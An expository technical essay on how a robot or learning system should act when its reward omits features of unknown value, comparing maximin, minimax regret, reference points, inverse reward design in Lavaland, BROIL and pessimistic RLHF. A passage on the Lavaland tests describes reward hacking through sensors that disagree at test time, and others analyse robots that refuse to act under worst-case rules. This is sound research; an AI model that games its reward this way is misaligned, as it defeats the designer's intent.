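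Minimax regret here favours the sentence with the fewest observed results. When almost nothing is known about an option, its midpoint lies near the middle of the range the planner has assumed, which can be higher than the well-documented record of the alternative. The robot can make the same mistake. If w could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000 and the detour is open, the outright chooser drives across the unknown ground instead of taking a safe route worth 6, because the midpoint value of crossing is 10.

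If the Utah planner could divide offenders between the two sentences, the largest regret would fall from 0.45 to about 0.25. Manski argues for dividing them because this limits both kinds of error, whereas a uniform policy avoids one kind but risks the whole of the other. He notes that laws or norms requiring equal treatment of equals often forbid such division. In *The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture*, Manski (2009) shows that divided treatment also minimises maximum regret in a large class of problems where welfare is not linear.

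### When the action cannot be split

The formula gives the same fraction whether the planner divides a population or tosses a coin, but a user who depends on a single toss can end up with more regret than the average. Suppose W is 50 and a hundred robots face a hundred patches of the same unknown ground. If twenty cross and eighty stay put, the average regret per delivery is at most 8, whatever the ground is worth. With one robot and one patch, that limit applies only to the average over possible tosses. The user's actual regret is 40 if the robot crosses and the penalty is 50, or 10 if it stays and the ground is worthless.

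The robot also has to abide by the result. If the coin toss favours crossing, the largest regret is 40 for crossing and 10 for staying, so a robot that reconsidered would stay or toss again. If a hundred robots run the same software and draw the same random number, they will all cross or all stay, which loses the benefit of dividing them.

Some actions allow an intermediate option in a single case. Manski's *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) considers drugs whose benefits and adverse effects both rise with the dose. A clinician can choose a dose for one patient, while a public-health planner can give different doses to different shares of a population. The robot's nearest equivalent to a lower dose is cutting the corner, which keeps most of the delivery's value and does less than half the damage. But if it drives a fifth of the way across and stops,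 it delivers no parcel and still disturbs a fifth of the ground. Other side effects, such as breaking a vase, can't be divided at all. The robot can then carry out the fraction only by choosing at random, which leaves a 20% chance of the whole harm.

Whether a coin is an acceptable substitute depends on how much the user minds large regrets. The formula treats a 20% chance of a regret of 40 as equal to a certain regret of 8. Some econometricians instead penalise the average squared regret, which, as Opocher explains, equals the square of the average regret plus the variance of regret. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) derives the best rule under this measure for a planner who has trial data. Under that rule, the planner always divides the population, however wide the range of possible effects.

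With squared regret, twenty of the hundred robots still cross. For the single robot, the expected squared regret is (1 − p) × 10² if the ground is worthless and p × 40² if the penalty is 50. These are equal when p is 1/17, or about 6%. A user who dislikes large regrets therefore wants a robot that cannot split the action to be much less likely to cross.

### What happens as the limits on w recede

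The results so far assume that W and G are finite. If only W grows, the probability of crossing, (b + G)/(W + G), falls towards zero, and the largest expected regret rises towards b + G, the regret of staying put. If W is infinite and G is finite, any chance of crossing makes the largest expected regret infinite, while staying put keeps it finite. Minimax regret then rules out novel effects, as maximin does, and the robot delivers only if it has an effect-free plan.

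The two rules do give different results if the robot cannot avoid damaging the ground. Maximin could not rank the plans of a robot that wore the ground down even while idling. Regret compares plans with one another at each weight, so damage common to all of them cancels out. If every available plan disturbs at least a square metre, a plan that disturbs only that much has finite regret, while a plan that disturbs a hectare has infinite regret. Under minimax regret, the robot keeps the damage as small as it can, and if every plan does the same damage, it chooses by task value.

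If G grows and everything else stays fixed, the probability of crossing rises towards one. If G is infinite and W is finite, staying put has infinite regret and crossing has finite regret, so the robot crosses at once, even if the possible penalty is enormous.

The most troubling case is when both limits grow together, although a symmetric range may look like a neutral way to represent ignorance. If W and G are equal, the probability of crossing is 1/2 + b/(2W), which tends to one half as W grows. If the robot meets lava and treats every weight between −1,000 and 1,000 as possible, it crosses with probability 0.505, and the value of the delivery contributes only half a percentage point of that. A robot that cannot randomise does worse, because the midpoint of the range is zero and it crosses the lava every time.

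The same coin flip appears in medical statistics. Opocher describes a rule that Stoye derived in 2012 for a planner whose trial only loosely predicts how a treatment will work for the people who will receive it. If the trial predicts this well enough, the planner adopts the treatment when it did better in the trial. If the trial predicts it less well, the planner adds random noise to the result before acting on it. If the trial predicts it poorly enough, the planner ignores the trial and adopts the treatment with probability one half. The robot is always in this last position because its training contained no evidence about w.

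The probability tends to one half only when the two bounds grow at the same rate. If W is always nine times G, it tends to one tenth, and other ratios give other limits. The robot that chooses outright crosses if W − G is below 20, so its choice depends on the difference between the bounds rather than their ratio. With W at a million, it crosses if G is 999,990 but not if G is 999,970, and nobody could state either bound that precisely.

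When both bounds are infinite, no limit gives an answer. Driving straight across has infinite regret because the owner may place an arbitrarily high value on keeping the ground intact, and staying put has infinite regret because the owner may place an arbitrarily high value on having it flattened. Every mixture of the two also has infinite regret, as does the detour. Minimax regret therefore cannot rank the detour above driving straight across, while maximin still picks the detour, which is worth 6 at any weight.

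The same problem arises in Manski's setting, where the data contain no information about unobserved outcomes. Manski points out that if an outcome has no upper or lower bound, we can't learn anything about a treatment's average effect from records alone, because the unobserved outcomes could take any value. His examples avoid this because survival and reoffending are yes-or-no outcomes, which he can code as 0 or 1, but the user's feelings about an unfamiliar kind of ground have no such natural scale.

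### Where bounds could come from

The owner could state a bound. People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, but they can often compare two prospects. Regan and Boutilier suggest turning a question about a numerical bound into a standard gamble, a choice between a sure outcome and a lottery. The designer might ask whether the owner would rather see the ground crossed or accept a 10% chance of losing a tree worth 200. If the owner prefers the crossing, and values gambles by their average, w is below 20, and the robot can cross outright. To answer, the owner has to know what the ground is, and the designer has to ask before the robot sets out unless the robot can ask later. Regan and Boutilier's procedure starts from a bounded set of rewards and narrows it by asking about midpoints, so it cannot supply the first bound.

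A second source is comparison with familiar things. Statisticians face a similar problem when they suspect that an unrecorded factor, such as motivation, influenced who joined a training programme. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) put a limit on how far such a factor could have shifted the odds of joining. To choose the limit, they leave out each recorded factor in turn, see how much the estimated odds change, and assume that the unrecorded factor matters about as much as the recorded ones. Where another method gives credible bounds on the programme's effect, they use those to set the limit instead.

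The limit Jin and colleagues choose affects who gets the programme. In their job training data, a method that assumes no hidden factors assigns almost everyone to training, while their method becomes more selective as they allow for stronger hidden factors. In their data on Head Start, an American preschool programme, the first method enrols no children, and theirs gives priority to children from poorer families. They maximise worst-case welfare or improvement rather than minimise regret, but a designer could borrow their way of choosing a limit.

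Suppose the known penalties are 1 for gravel, 3 for grass and 12 for flowerbeds. By analogy, the designer might set W for unknown ground at 12, and the robot would cross. Leaving out one of the known penalties, as Jin and colleagues do, shows why this is risky. If the designer had never thought of flowerbeds, the highest known penalty would be 3, and the true penalty for a flowerbed would be four times the supposed maximum. Designers set penalties for the features that came to mind, and there is little reason to expect the ones they overlooked, such as the lava missing from Alice's list, to be milder.

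Sometimes the total loss has a natural cap. *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice* (2021) gives the example of a policy that has a known cost and can do no other harm, so its net effect cannot fall below minus that cost, though its benefit may have no upper limit. If the unknown ground belongs to a garden worth 300 in all, and nothing outside the garden is at risk, the loss from crossing cannot exceed 300, and the robot crosses with probability 1/30. Such a cap also covers many novel features at once.

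A cap on what someone has to pay is less useful, because the bound has to limit the harm to the owner rather than the company's bill. Opocher interprets maximum regret as the most that a policymaker could owe if the policymaker had to compensate people for every wrong decision. A designer might therefore set W at the limit of the company's insurance. But if the insurance pays 300 and the damage comes to 3,000, the owner still bears the other 2,700.

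Setting the bound W too high can never cause more regret than the value of the delivery, but there is no limit to the regret from setting it too low. Suppose the designer sets W at 50 and G at 0, so the robot crosses with probability 0.2, but the true penalty is 500. The expected regret is then 0.2 × 490 = 98, rather than the maximum of 8 that would hold if W were a correct bound. If the designer instead sets W at 500 and the ground is worthless, the robot crosses with probability 0.02 and the expected regret is 9.8. A careful designer will therefore err on the high side, and as W rises the robot again approaches refusal, so the worst-case thinking that minimax regret was meant to moderate returns in the choice of W.

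Even a well-chosen range covers only the possibilities someone has listed. Manski describes the set of possible states in decision theory as a list of "known unknowns", and he wants it to be based on plausible theory combined with data. There are no data about the value of a novel feature, so its range has to be based on theory alone. And if the robot has no feature for beetles, a bound on the ground's value to the owner does not cover a rare beetle living in it.

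### Rescaling every reward to the same range

Without bounds on the weight w, the designer can also rescale the values of the available plans for each possible w, so that the worst plan scores 0 and the best scores 1. Regret then cannot exceed 1, even if w can be any real number.

When the only options are crossing and staying put, crossing has a rescaled value of 1 and staying put has a rescaled value of 0 if w is below 10. These values are reversed if w is above 10. Each plan has a largest regret of 1, so a robot that must choose outright has no reason to prefer either. A robot that can randomise crosses with probability one half, which reduces its largest expected regret to one half.

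These scores match the payoffs in an example in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, where Manski shows that even maximin leads to a fair coin toss. Maximin and minimax regret agree here because the best plan always scores 1, so regret is 1 minus the score.

The drawback of this solution is that the robot no longer responds to the size of the harm. As long as some possible weights favour crossing and others favour staying put, it crosses with probability one half, whether the largest possible penalty is 11 or 11 million and whether the delivery is a newspaper or a transplant organ.

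Even with the detour open, the robot still sometimes crosses. Suppose the penalty w can be any number from 0 upwards. If the ground is worthless, the three plans are worth 10, 6 and 0, so the detour scores 0.6 and has a regret of 0.4. If the penalty is 10 or more, the detour scores 1 and crossing scores 0. The robot equalizes its regret in the two cases by crossing with probability 2/7 (about 29%), although the detour is perfectly safe and would lose the user at most 4 units. If bonuses are unlimited too, the detour's largest regret approaches 1, and the robot again crosses half the time.

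Rescaling makes sense when the candidate rewards are in units that can't be compared, as they might be if they represented different people's preferences. But the robot measures w in the same units as the delivery, so it can compare a penalty of 11 million with a parcel worth 10. Rescaling discards this information about their relative size.

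## The reference point: what each outcome is compared with

Rescaling loses information because it stretches or shrinks the plans' values by a different factor at each weight. Minimax regret makes a milder adjustment. At each weight it subtracts the same number from the value of every plan, so the gaps between plans keep their size. Maximin subtracts nothing. Both rules are therefore versions of one formula:

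choose the plan with the largest value of min over w of [U(plan, w) − c(w)].

The reference point c(w) can vary with the weight but not with the plan. If c(w) is 0, the formula is maximin. If c(w) is the value of the best plan under w, the bracket equals minus the regret, so the formula picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A designer can also subtract the value of staying put or the value of what a human demonstrator did. Researchers call the comparison with a demonstrator baseline regret. A reference point that is the same at every weight does not affect the choice, because it shifts every plan's worst case by the same amount.

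Suppose w lies between 0 and 15, the detour is open, and a demonstrator once drove straight across the unknown ground. The entries below are the lowest values of U − c.

| Reference point c(w) | Cross | Detour | Stay put | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximin) | −5 | 6 | 0 | Detour |
| Value of staying put | −5 | 6 | 0 | Detour |
| Value of the demonstrator's crossing | 0 | −4 | −10 | Cross |
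| Value of the best plan (minimax regret) | −11 | −4 | −10 | Detour |

The robot has the same information in all four cases, but staying put ranks below crossing when the reference is the demonstrator's crossing and above it with the other three references. The largest regret of crossing is 11, up from 5 without the detour, because the detour is now the best plan if w is 15. Subtracting the value of staying put changes nothing here, because that value is 0 at every weight. When the reference is the demonstrator's plan, that plan always scores 0, so the robot departs from it only for a plan that is at least as good at every weight in the uncertainty set. In this example, the robot would cross however large W was. Crossing is sensible if the demonstrator knew what the ground was, but if the demonstrator had never thought about it, the robot copies the mistake.

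The reference point also determines which plans the robot can consider when the weight w can be any number, positive or negative. If the reference is a plan, the bracket is the difference in task value minus w times the difference in effect. Unless the two effects are equal, some weight makes it arbitrarily low, so the robot can consider only plans that change the feature by as much as the reference plan. That amount is zero under maximin, and it is whatever the demonstrator did when the demonstrator is the reference. Minimax regret has no fixed reference plan, since the best plan changes with w, and regret stays finite only if all the available plans have the same effect.

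### Costs that no plan can avoid

Now suppose the owner has confirmed that the ground is worthless, but the robot's motor hums for an hour whether the robot delivers the parcel or stays put. Every plan therefore changes the novel feature, the hum, by one unit. The robot doesn't know the penalty per unit, w, which can be any number from 0 up.

| Plan | Value | Value minus that of staying put | Regret |
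|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 − w | 10 | 0 |
| Detour | 6 − w | 6 | 4 |
| Stay put | −w | 0 | 10 |

Regret can rank these plans although maximin cannot, as with the robot that wore the ground down while idling. Subtracting the value of staying put also cancels the penalty for the hum, and the robot crosses with either reference point.

A cost common to every option can distort a maximin choice even if it is finite. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) discusses planners who must decide how much electricity generation Britain needs without knowing how many homes will burn hydrogen for heat. If hydrogen heating is widespread, somebody has to pay for hydrogen infrastructure, which the electricity planners can't affect. If they apply maximin to costs, choosing the plan with the lowest worst-case cost, the cost of that infrastructure can determine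 which plan they choose, and it is also hard to estimate.

Suppose that if homes use hydrogen, the infrastructure costs 100, and generation costs 10 with a small fleet of power stations or 11 with a large one. If homes use electric heat pumps instead, there is no hydrogen infrastructure to pay for, but the small fleet leads to blackouts and costs 60 in total, while the large one still costs 11. The highest total cost is 110 with the small fleet and 111 with the large one, so planners using maximin build the small fleet. This saves 1 if homes use hydrogen but costs 49 more if they use heat pumps. The largest regret is 49 with the small fleet and 1 with the large one, so planners using minimax regret build the large fleet, whatever the hydrogen infrastructure costs.

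Anderson and Zachary also compare the rules on random problems with three decisions and two equally likely scenarios, in which each cost is an independent draw between 0 and 1. The average cost is 0.3429 when the planner minimises the worst cost and, in their simulations, 0.3286 when the planner minimises the worst regret. Neither rule does badly, since the lowest possible average is 0.325, which a planner gets by choosing the decision with the lowest average cost across the scenarios. But if every decision costs an extra 2 in one scenario, a planner who minimises the worst cost ignores the other scenario, and the average, leaving out the extra 2, rises to 0.375, while the result for regret doesn't change.

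Subtracting a reference point does not make a worst-case rule less dependent on extremes. In 2015, National Grid, which operated Britain's electricity system, used minimax regret to recommend how much capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. It considered 19 scenarios, valued unmet demand at £17,000 per megawatt-hour, and put the cost of new capacity at £49,000 per megawatt. Anderson and Zachary show that the recommendation, 47.8 gigawatts, depended on only the two most extreme scenarios. The other 17 could have changed without affecting it, as long as none became more extreme than those two. The robot's choice depends on W and G in the same way. Anderson and Zachary say that minimax regret largely replaces the problem of choosing probabilities with that of choosing the extreme scenarios.

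### Utility functions set to zero at the status quo

A designer who wants a machine to have little impact can use the machine's inaction as the reference point and apply maximin to whole utility functions, each of which assigns a number to every outcome. The designer lists all the utility functions that the user might have and shifts each one by a constant so that it is 0 at the status quo, meaning what the machine predicts will happen if it shuts down at once. This shift doesn't change the preferences that the function represents. The machine then picks the plan whose lowest expected utility across the list is highest.

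Shutting down scores 0 under every function, so the machine acts only if it expects no function on the list to fall below its status quo value. This may leave it unable to act at all. If the list includes both a function and its negative, any plan that raises one lowers the other, so the machine has to leave both unchanged. A novel feature creates such a pair if a change in it could be either welcome or unwelcome.

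Another difficulty is that the machine concentrates on whichever function is hardest to improve. Suppose it has ten hours and two possible utility functions. An hour's work raises the first by 1 or the second by 0.01. To make the smaller of the two gains as large as possible, the machine spends about 9.9 hours on the second function, and each function rises by only about 0.1.

The designer can loosen the rule by adding a small multiple of an ordinary task score to the worst-case term. If a delivery raises the task score by 10 and the multiple is 0.01, the machine will accept an expected loss of at most 0.1 under any function on the list. Because this limit applies only to the average loss, the machine has to calculate that average using everything it already knows. Otherwise, it might cause damage in the actual situation and offset it with gains in a situation it could have ruled out.

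Maximin is compatible with some learning. Suppose there are two possible utility functions. One outcome is worth 5 under the first function and 0 under the second, another is worth 0 and 5, and a compromise is worth 3 under both. Without further information, the machine picks the compromise, which guarantees 3. Now suppose that it will first see a signal that identifies the right function three times in four. If it follows the signal, its expected utility is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 under either function, so maximin favours following it. The machine has to know how reliable the signal is, but it needs no prior over the two functions. Any signal that is right more than 60% of the time is worth following.

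The ladder's owner, by contrast, ignored a free test that was right 99% of the time. A signal can improve on the compromise under both functions because the compromise is not the best choice under either. But replacing the ladder is already the best choice if the ladder is defective, and staying put is already the best choice if the ground has a penalty of 15 and there is no detour, so a fallible signal can only make those cases worse. Learning from such a signal therefore does not stop the robot from refusing to cross.

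### Inverse reward design and Lavaland

The best-known application of maximin to novel features is inverse reward design, the method that treats Alice's written reward as evidence about the reward she wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put the assumption about Alice into a formula:

P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the written weights produce in training).

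The parameter β measures how well Alice designs rewards. If β is zero, her reward carries no information, and as β rises, the robot treats her reward as stronger evidence. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to get a posterior, its updated probability distribution over the true weights.

The normalising constant, which makes the probabilities add up to one, is hard to compute because it involves every reward that Alice could have written, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two shortcuts. One uses a random sample of alternative rewards, and the other replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over possible courses of events, a formula borrowed from methods that infer rewards from demonstrations. In effect, the second makes the robot act as if it had seen β demonstrations of the behaviour that Alice's reward produces in training. With either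 shortcut, the robot then draws a set of weights from the posterior and plans for the worst one.

The method was tested in Lavaland, a grid of cells through which a robot moves in four directions. The true reward favours reaching a target quickly, keeping off grass and avoiding lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The experiment compared how often the robot entered lava with how often a robot that took the written reward literally did so.

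In the simplest version, the robot had a sensor reading for lava, but Alice had never had reason to consider its weight. A second version tested reward hacking, where a machine scores well without doing what the designer wanted. The robot had two sensors that agreed throughout training, but at test time one gave lava the same reading as grass and the other gave it the same reading as the target. In both versions, the robot that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than the literal one. In the reward-hacking version, it headed for the target on which both sensors agreed.

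In the harder versions, the robot saw 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain, with no indicator for lava. In one version, the designer collected 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target, scored them −0.2, 0.1 and 1, and fitted a linear formula to predict the scores from the raw numbers. The method worked about as well there as in the simple versions. In the other, the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as grass, dirt or target and then scored the labels. Every method did much worse, because the classifier had to give lava one of those three labels and had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava cell as the target.

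These results show that a robot can avoid a hazard its designer forgot, but not what it gives up by being cautious, because a robot that never moved would also have entered no lava and achieved a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot also avoids potentially good things, such as a giant pot of gold. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this problem.

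### Where a feature is zero

Maximin has an implicit reference point, which depends on how the designer measures the features. So far, the novel feature has been the amount of ground that the robot disturbs. Suppose the designer instead records the amount left intact, worth w per unit to the user. Crossing leaves none intact and is worth 10, while staying put leaves one unit intact and is worth w, so crossing is still better by 10 − w.

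With w between 0 and 15, the lowest value is now 10 for crossing and 0 for staying put. Maximin therefore has the robot cross the lava, even though it is the cautious rule, and would do so even if w had no upper limit. The designer only added w to the value of both plans, which is the same as setting c(w) to −w. Averaging leads to the same choice under either measurement, because both plans gain the average of w. Minimax regret does too, because the best value at each weight also rises by w.

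Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this problem in general terms in an appendix. For any two actions, the features can be shifted so that the second action's features are all zero. A robot that plans for the worst weight then chooses the second action unless the first is better at every weight it considers possible. Since the zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, they call this behaviour clearly undesirable. The problem arises only when the robot plans. They prove that shifting the training features does not change the posterior, so two robots could draw the same conclusions from Alice's reward and still act in opposite ways.

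They tried three reference points:

- **The initial state.** The designer sets the features of the starting state to zero. The robot then tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure about the weights, much as it does when c(w) is the value of staying put.
- **Training behaviour.** The designer subtracts the average features that Alice's reward produced in training. A very uncertain robot then tries to reproduce them. This is baseline regret with the robot's own training record in the role of the demonstrator.
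- **The logarithm of a sum over alternatives.** For each sampled weight, the robot adds up exp(value) over all possible courses of events, takes the logarithm, and subtracts the result.

The training reference did best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the test maps resembled the training map, so the robot could usually find a detour like the routes it knew. They expect the right choice of reference point to vary with the situation. A robot in a place where every route was new would have no familiar route to take.

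The logarithm is a softened version of regret. If there are n plans, the logarithm of the sum of exp(U) exceeds the highest U by an amount between 0 and log n. A plan's score is therefore minus its regret, minus that amount. For the two plans from the first tables, with w between 0 and 15, the largest softened regrets are about 5.007 for crossing and 10.00005 for staying put, compared with 5 and 10 for ordinary regret.

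Ordinary and softened regret can lead to different choices when there are many similar plans. Suppose W is 7 and the detour is open. The largest regret is 3 for crossing and 4 for the detour, so the robot crosses, and softened regret gives nearly the same figures. If the robot instead lists a thousand detours that differ only in trivial ways, ordinary regret doesn't change, because the copies are no better than the original. But the largest softened regret becomes 9.9 for crossing and 7.0 for a detour, so the robot takes a detour. This could happen in a grid, where thousands of paths can lead to the same place. Softened regret also depends on the unit of value, because dividing every value by ten makes the amount added by softening ten times as important.

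### One worst case per route or one per step

A robot can find the worst weight for a whole route, or it can find the worst weight for each step separately and add up the results. The second method is more cautious because it lets the weight change from step to step. Suppose the owner has said that exactly one of two patches is a seedbed with a penalty of 15, and a route worth 20 crosses both. The route is certain to incur one penalty of 15, so its worst value is 5. If the robot takes the worst case at each step, it counts both patches as seedbeds and gives the route a value of −10.

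In the tests by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, taking the minimum at each step, rather than once for the whole route, made a larger difference than any choice of reference point. It kept the robot safe much more reliably and is also easier to compute. They suspect that it made up for having few samples. Suppose three kinds of terrain are hazardous, and each sampled set of weights has an independent 10% chance of giving any one of them a high penalty. With 100 samples, each terrain is almost certain to get a high penalty in at least one sample, but the chance that at least one of the 100 penalises all three heavily is below 10%. A robot that takes one worst case for a whole route across all three would therefore usually underestimate at least one hazard.

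Drawing more samples makes the robot more cautious. If the posterior for w is a normal distribution, the largest of 100 samples is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9 above it. This average keeps growing slowly, without limit, as more samples are drawn. Suppose the posterior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, and there is no detour. The robot stays put if any sampled penalty exceeds 10. The chance of this is about 4% with 100 samples and about 99% with 10,000, even though the robot has the same information about the ground in both cases.

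### Averaging over the worst tail

A more stable measure is the average over a fixed share of the worst outcomes, known as conditional value at risk. For the normal posterior above, the penalties in the worst 5% average about 6.2, and extra samples only make the estimate more precise. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine this measure with the ordinary average. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy with the highest value of

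λ × (average performance) + (1 − λ) × (average performance in the worst tail),

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ at 1, the robot averages over the whole posterior. With λ at 0, it considers only the tail, and as the tail shrinks to the single worst sample the rule approaches the worst-case formula.

For the same posterior, crossing is worth 10 on average and about 3.8 in the worst 5% of cases. If the detour is open, the robot crosses when λ is above about 0.35. The measure also fits the theorem of Gilboa and Schmeidler, where a person ranks acts by their lowest expected value over a set of distributions. With equally likely samples, the average of the worst 5% is the lowest expected value over all distributions that make no sample more than 20 times as likely as the posterior does. The axioms do not specify the set, but an engineer can choose it by choosing what share of cases to include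 in the tail.

BROIL defines performance in two ways. The robust version uses the policy's value, so c is 0. The baseline-regret version subtracts the demonstrator's value under the same reward. Brown and colleagues point out that the demonstrator's average value is a constant and drops out of the first term, so the reference point affects only the tail.

Their main test shows how much the reference point matters. A demonstrator moves through white cells to an exit, and the robot has to find its own way from a part of the grid the demonstration didn't cover. Some shortcuts pass through red cells. The robot doesn't know the penalty for either colour, though the demonstration suggests that white is better. With 2,000 reward functions sampled from the posterior and λ at 0, the robust version took a shortcut through a red cell, while the baseline-regret version avoided red altogether. As λ rose,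 the baseline-regret version began to take shortcuts too, and with λ at 1 it cut through the red cells.

A small example shows why only the robust version entered the unfamiliar cells. Suppose the long route, which the demonstrator took, crosses five white cells, and the short route crosses two white cells and one red cell. Under one hypothesis, the penalty is 3 for each white cell and 4 for each red cell. Under the other, it is 1 for each white cell and 6 for each red cell.

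| Route | White 3, red 4 | White 1, red 6 | Lowest value | Lowest value minus the demonstrator's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | −15 | −5 | −15 | 0 |
| Short | −10 | −8 | −10 | −3 |

Without a reference point, the worst case is that every cell carries a high penalty, so the robot does best by leaving quickly. If the robot subtracts the demonstrator's value, the penalty on white cells largely cancels, and the worst case is that red is much worse than white. Subtracting the demonstrator's value seems better for avoiding novel features, provided the demonstrator had a reason to stay on white.

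Brown and colleagues compare BROIL with an older method that also uses the demonstrator as a reference but plans for the worst of all rewards up to a given size, including rewards that the demonstration contradicts. Since any feature might be good or bad under such rewards, a robot can be sure of doing as well as the demonstrator only by matching the demonstrator's total for every feature. The robot using the older method avoided the red cells, but it moved at random to match these totals and didn't always reach the exit quickly. BROIL did better on both average and tail performance, though the result is less impressive because they measured performance over the posterior that BROIL had optimised.

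They also tried the robust version without a demonstrator, on a problem in which a factory manager must decide when to replace machine parts. The cost of neglect is low on average but occasionally very high. With λ at 1, the manager never replaced anything. With λ at 0 and a tail of 1%, the manager always replaced parts in the oldest machines and replaced them at random in two of the younger age groups.

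BROIL still needs a posterior, and for a novel feature the posterior is no better than the prior. In the grid experiment, Brown and colleagues scaled every sampled set of weights to length one because scaling any single reward doesn't change which policy is best for it. But when a robot compares worst cases across rewards, the scaling caps the penalty on any feature and, like rescaling to a common range, puts value in different units under different hypotheses.

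### A version for continuous movement

The original BROIL works only for problems with a limited number of states and known transition probabilities. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) adapts it to robots that move continuously and learn by trial and error. After each batch of trials, the program scores the robot's behaviour under every sampled reward and adjusts the policy, giving extra weight to the rewards under which the policy does worst. Training can become unstable when λ is near 0. In one navigation task, the policy for λ = 0 had worse average and tail performance than the one for λ = 0.2.

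One of their experiments tests a novel feature. A robot arm learned from five comparisons between demonstrations, none of which entered a certain region of the table. At test time, the region sometimes lay between the arm and its goal. The sampled weights for the region ranged from −1 to 1, where 1 meant entering it was good. The average weight happened to be positive, although the demonstrations contained no information about the region.

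| Method | Steps in the unknown region | Steps at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Single most likely reward | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Average reward | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| Policy-gradient BROIL | 1.7 | 102.0 |

Each figure is an average over trials of 200 steps. With λ at 0.15 and a tail of 10%, the arm avoided the region and still reached the goal, so it had an option equivalent to a detour. The difference in time at the target is small compared with the standard deviations between trials, which were 60 to 70 steps, and the experiment used only three training runs. The difference in visits to the unknown region is more persuasive. In another test, a robot learned from three comparisons how to pick up rubbish. It collected 8.4 pieces per trial with BROIL, compared with 3.4 for the best of five other methods, though Javed and colleagues report this result for the best-performing value of λ.

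A third task shows that the zero point still matters. A cart balances a pole on a track and earns b times its position, where b is somewhere between −1 and 0.2. Javed and colleagues measure position from the centre and describe staying in the middle, where the reward is 0 whatever b is, as the robust solution. If they had measured position from the left end, the worst case would have been b = −1, and the robust cart would have gone to the left end. If they had measured from the right end, it would have gone to the right. For trials of equal length, moving the zero point adds the same amount to every policy's total reward at each value of b, so it doesn't change which positions the designer prefers.

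### Rewards learned from comparisons

The same problem arises for any system that learns a reward from people's comparisons. A comparison shows which of two outcomes a person prefers, so it gives information only about the difference between their rewards. Adding the same constant to every outcome's reward, whether 100 or minus a million, would not change any comparison. Unless something else fixes this constant, it lowers every policy's worst case without limit, as the robot's hum does, and maximin cannot rank the policies.

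*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore subtracts the value of a reference policy from each policy's value. The algorithm keeps all the rewards that fit the recorded comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one, then chooses the policy with the largest worst-case lead over the reference policy across those rewards. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the reference policy essential for the same reason.

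Researchers have since applied the idea to language models that learn from people's comparisons of their answers. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), an adversary selects a reward that makes the model's lead over a baseline policy small but still fits the comparisons reasonably well. This is meant to stop the model from exploiting answers that score well only because there is little data on them. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds the pessimism into the reward and also uses a reference policy. If the true reward is among the candidates, its main theorem guarantees performance comparable to that of any policy in a certain class that the data cover well. By definition, the data do not cover a policy that depends on a novel feature.

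## Objections to minimax regret

Minimax regret compares each plan with the best plan available, so adding or removing a plan can change the comparison. The robot's choice can therefore depend on a plan it never carries out, which is called menu dependence.

### How a second route stops the robot

Suppose the robot must choose outright and has no detour. Route A, the direct route, is worth 10 and disturbs one unit of unknown ground with a penalty w₁ between 0 and 15. As before, the largest regret is 5 for A and 10 for staying put, so the robot takes A. The robot then discovers route B, which is worth 9. It avoids A's ground but disturbs one unit of a different unknown ground, with a penalty w₂ also between 0 and 15.

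| Regret | w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0 | w₁ = 0, w₂ = 15 | w₁ = 15, w₂ = 0 | w₁ = 15, w₂ = 15 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0 | 0 | 14 | 5 | 14 |
| Route B | 1 | 16 | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| Stay put | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

The robot now stays put. If B were the only route, the robot would take it, because B's largest regret would be 6, compared with 9 for staying put. The robot delivers the parcel when either route is the only one available, but not when both are available.

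Adding B raises A's largest regret from 5 to 14 because, if A's ground carries a penalty and B's is harmless, a robot that chooses A loses 5 when it could have gained 9 from B. A robot that stays put also misses that gain of 9, but its largest regret arises when A's ground is harmless, and adding B does not change that regret.

The robot stays put if B is worth anything between 5 and 12.5, so B need not be nearly as good as A to have this effect. If both penalties can be as high as W, the robot takes A only when W is below 11, down from 20 when A was the only route. If B is also worth 10, the limit falls to 10, the same as under maximin, so one equally good route over different ground removes all the extra tolerance that minimax regret had.

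### Chernoff's objection and the reply

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in *Rational Selection of Decision Functions* (1954) that minimax regret can let an undesirable option affect the choice among the others. He considered this objection very serious. He also doubted that differences in utility measure regret, since a drop from 5 to 3 might not be equivalent to a drop from 11 to 9.

Chernoff also complained that under minimax regret a tiny advantage in one state can outweigh a large advantage in another. Suppose plan X is worth 0 in one state and 98 in another, while plan Y is worth 1 and 0. If these are the only plans, the robot chooses X, because its largest regret is 1 and Y's is 98. If a reckless plan worth 100 in the first state and −10 in the second is added, the largest regrets become 100 for X, 99 for Y and 108 for the reckless plan, so the robot chooses Y. This is another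 case of menu dependence, because with only two plans minimax regret always favours the one with the larger possible advantage.

The usual reply is that missing out on a better option is a real loss. If the robot takes A and ruins a seedbed when B's ground was harmless, the user ends up with 14 less than was possible, and it would be odd to count only 5 of that.

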